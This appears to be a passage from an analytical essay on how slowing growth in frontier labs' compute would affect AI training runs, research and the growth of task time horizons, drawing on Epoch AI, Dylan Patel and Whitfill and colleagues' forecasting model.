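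A lab whose total compute is still growing can spread the shift over a longer period. In the table below, total compute doubles every year, training still grows fourfold, and inference keeps its 40% share.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Final training | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Inference | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Experiments and other research | 50 | 80 | 80 |

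The lab's training runs would keep growing at their earlier rate for two years after its overall compute growth slowed. In the third year, training would need 640 of the lab's 800 units, leaving half of what inference needs and nothing for research. Epoch AI similarly estimated in 2025 that labs could keep training compute growing fivefold for one or two years by reallocating compute. Research would be affected sooner, and in this example it gets no additional compute in the second year.

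Larger runs face obstacles besides money. Patel estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. That is at most 33 megawatt-years. Anthropic had around 1,400 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the run used about 2% of what that capacity could provide in a year. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, used even less power at any one time.

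Patel says Anthropic didn't use more of its fleet for training partly because coordinating chips at different sites is difficult, and because having a model make more practice attempts does not always improve it. A lab could in principle move a great deal of compute into training, but it may need new methods before the extra chips help much. Patel expects training's share to rise as AI takes over more research and as labs develop continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release.

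A smaller run can also produce a better model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while its research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks competition discouraged OpenAI from spending the extra time a larger run would have taken. So the size of the final run is a poor guide to how much compute a lab used to develop a model.

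### Whether labs will take compute from their customers

Patel expects inference to use a shrinking share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas most people expect its share to grow as AI spreads. He argues that an extra megawatt is worth more to a lab for building a better model than for serving customers, even very profitable ones. On this view, a lab sells access to its models mainly to pay for the next ones.

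Anthropic's accounts fit his prediction so far. The share of its compute that served users fell from as much as 49% to at most 34% in a year, even though the company said customers wanted more than it could supply. OpenAI moved the other way in 2025, when inference rose from about a quarter of its compute to about half. Patel also points out that Anthropic's revenue growth levelled off in mid-2026 while its compute kept growing, and concludes that the new capacity went to research. This is weaker evidence because price cuts or customers leaving for OpenAI would have had the same effect on revenue.

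Shareholders may object if a lab moves compute from customers to training. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a lab with 20 gigawatts that shifts another 10% of its compute this way. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion in annual revenue. Dylan Patel thinks the labs' boards would accept this. At Anthropic, shareholders could do little to stop such a shift, because a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Zvi.

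### Why training runs cannot get much longer

Labs can also enlarge a training run by making it longer. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But a run that lasts too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so waiting a year before starting makes each dollar of compute about four times as useful (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). For a run that has to finish on a given date:

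useful compute = length of run × 4.05^(−length of run), with length in years

The best length for a training run is 1 ÷ ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. A twelve-month run finishing on the same date would be 40% longer but achieve about 6% less, because it would have started with older chips and methods. Because the rates at which chips and methods improve are uncertain, Epoch AI puts the limit between 6 and 14 months.

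If run lengths kept growing at the same pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) unless labs used more chips. Patel estimates that pre-training for Mythos took only about two months, so some labs may still be able to train for longer if they accept a later release.

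A general slowdown would make slightly longer training runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, developers would lose less by starting a run early, and the best run length would rise to about twelve months.

### From compute growth to capability growth

Reallocation and longer runs can delay a slowdown but not prevent it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of a slowdown on capabilities using METR's time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

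Their model has four steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A). A lab whose algorithms are twice as good needs half as much compute for the same result.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute (E). Further improvements may get harder to find:

   yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

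   Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, the two effects combine into one equation:

   growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

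The factor γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes γ(1 + λ/β) equal to 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89.

The equation uses logarithmic growth rates, so a lab that slows from fourfold growth a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling) halves its growth rate, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double. The table applies the equation to growth rates from earlier sections, assuming that a lab's research compute grows as fast as its total compute.

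| Yearly growth in compute | Circumstances | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | labs grow as fast as recent world supply | 10 months |
| 1.8-fold | AI spending is a fixed share of an economy growing 30% a year | 16 months |
| 1.4-fold | AI spending is a fixed share of an economy growing 3% a year | 28 months |

The equation also shows why a lab gains so little by moving compute from experiments to final training. If final training rises from 10% to 40% of the lab's compute, the time horizon at first rises 1.9-fold (4^0.454). But if that compute comes from experiments, cutting their share from 50% to 20%, algorithms gradually fall behind where they would have been, and the lasting gain shrinks to about 1.3-fold. If it comes from serving customers instead, the lab keeps the whole 1.9-fold gain.

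Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028, and then its growth slows. They forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones face longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

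### How well the evidence supports the model

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will always look proportional, even if neither causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a test in which compute varied but algorithms did not. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families each contain models of several sizes, trained in nearly the same way. If the equation is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

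The result was close to that. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.91). The lines levelled off slightly for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data, which is inefficient for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.95.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families, and many of the 30 points come from the same models measured on different benchmarks. For Qwen, the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. If the remaining levelling off is real, each increase in compute helps less than the last, and delays become much longer. The ability to do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

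The experiment also tests only the effect of training compute, not whether algorithms would improve more slowly if labs had fewer chips for experiments, and the forecast depends heavily on that. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, algorithms and training compute each contributed about half of the growth in time horizons.

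If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year and algorithmic progress slows too, as the model assumes, time horizons double every 14 months. If algorithms instead keep improving 3.5-fold a year, time horizons double every 9 months, and would still double every 14 or 15 months even if compute stopped growing.

OpenAI's budget supports the assumption that experiments matter. In 2024 it spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs, which would make little sense if good ideas needed hardly any compute. But a lab short of chips would drop its least useful experiments first, so the true effect probably lies between the two cases.

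The spending projections are also out of date. They date from September 2025, and the labs have since ordered far more. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments alone, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Higher spending in 2027 and 2028 would allow more progress before the slowdown but would also use up the headroom sooner.

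### Task lengths have grown faster than compute

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the model would predict. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year. Under the estimates above, research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year to produce that. Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, faster than its total compute spending but well short of tenfold.

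Something other than compute must therefore have contributed. Labs may have found better ways to train models for long coding tasks, the kind METR measures. The gain could be temporary, in which case the older trend would be a better guide to the 2030s. The gain could also mean that algorithms depend less on compute than the model assumes.

Under the seven-month trend, month-long tasks were about six doublings away in late 2025. At the faster rate of four months per doubling, AI would be able to do them around the end of 2027, before compute growth slows on OpenAI's old projection. Anthropic similarly expects that in 2027, if the trend holds, AI will manage tasks that take a person weeks. A later slowdown would then delay AI's ability to do tasks that take many months or years, but not those that take weeks.

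### Whether AI researchers could replace missing compute

By design, the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. It assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which labour matters. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would reduce the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

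Hiring more people therefore makes little difference, but AI labour could grow much faster. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use for this version, research labour would have to grow six- to sevenfold a year to fully offset a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. If labour grew fourfold a year, it would offset about two-thirds of the loss.

Anthropic reports that its staff wrote code themselves in its early years, then used chatbots for short pieces, and since 2025 have used agents that can write and edit whole files. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An eightfold rise over about a year and a half is a fourfold rise per year.

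The amount of code written is a poor measure of research labour, however. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers may write more of it for less important tasks, and people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The figures also come from Anthropic, which had reasons to present the change as dramatic. Fortune reported that the company was preparing to sell shares while urging an industry-wide pause because AI might soon improve itself.

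AI systems that do research also need compute, which leaves less for experiments, and new ideas are of limited use to a lab that can test only a fraction of them. The version of the model that includes labour assumes that labour can partly replace experiments at any scale. If some discoveries can only come from large experiments, the loss from slower compute growth would be harder to offset than the calculation suggests.

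According to Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Labs that share this view have another reason to put research ahead of serving customers when compute becomes scarce.

### What labs with little compute have achieved

Some developers make good models with a small fraction of the compute that OpenAI or Anthropic has. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance's, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, and he considers their models not far behind the best available to the public. He forecasts that Anthropic will have at least 25 to 50 times as much power as each of them by the end of 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared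 with OpenAI's $5 billion.

Better algorithms explain part of this. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a lab with 25 to 50 times less compute could match the leader's present results in about three to three and a half years. The difference in total compute overstates the gap in research compute, because Anthropic also has many more customers to serve. But if the Chinese labs are much less than three years behind, they must also be learning from the leaders.

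A lab that is behind can learn from published papers and rumours which methods work, and so skip many failed experiments. It can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

A lab that copies should need fewer experiments and so could devote more of its research compute to final training. MiniMax's 22.6% share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's to about 12% as well. Three companies are too few to establish whether copying raises the share. A lab that can copy cheaply also could not necessarily reach the frontier cheaply, because followers rely on discoveries the leaders paid for.

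Slower compute growth at the frontier would let trailing developers catch up. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon compete with nearly free alternatives, which would leave it less money for compute and could slow its progress further.

### Slower progress without a halt

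Epoch AI points out that progress would continue after the headroom ran out, because companies can train new models and test new ideas even with a fixed amount of compute. If AI spending grew only as fast as today's economy, time horizons would still double about every 28 months under the equation above. That is a quarter of the 2019–2025 rate, but over a decade it would make the tasks AI can do almost twenty times as long.

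A frontier lab would still have a lot of compute even if its supply never grew again. Patel's figures imply that a lab with 5 gigawatts could repeat the pre-training of Mythos with less than 1% of a year's compute. It could use the rest to serve customers and find better ways to train the next model.
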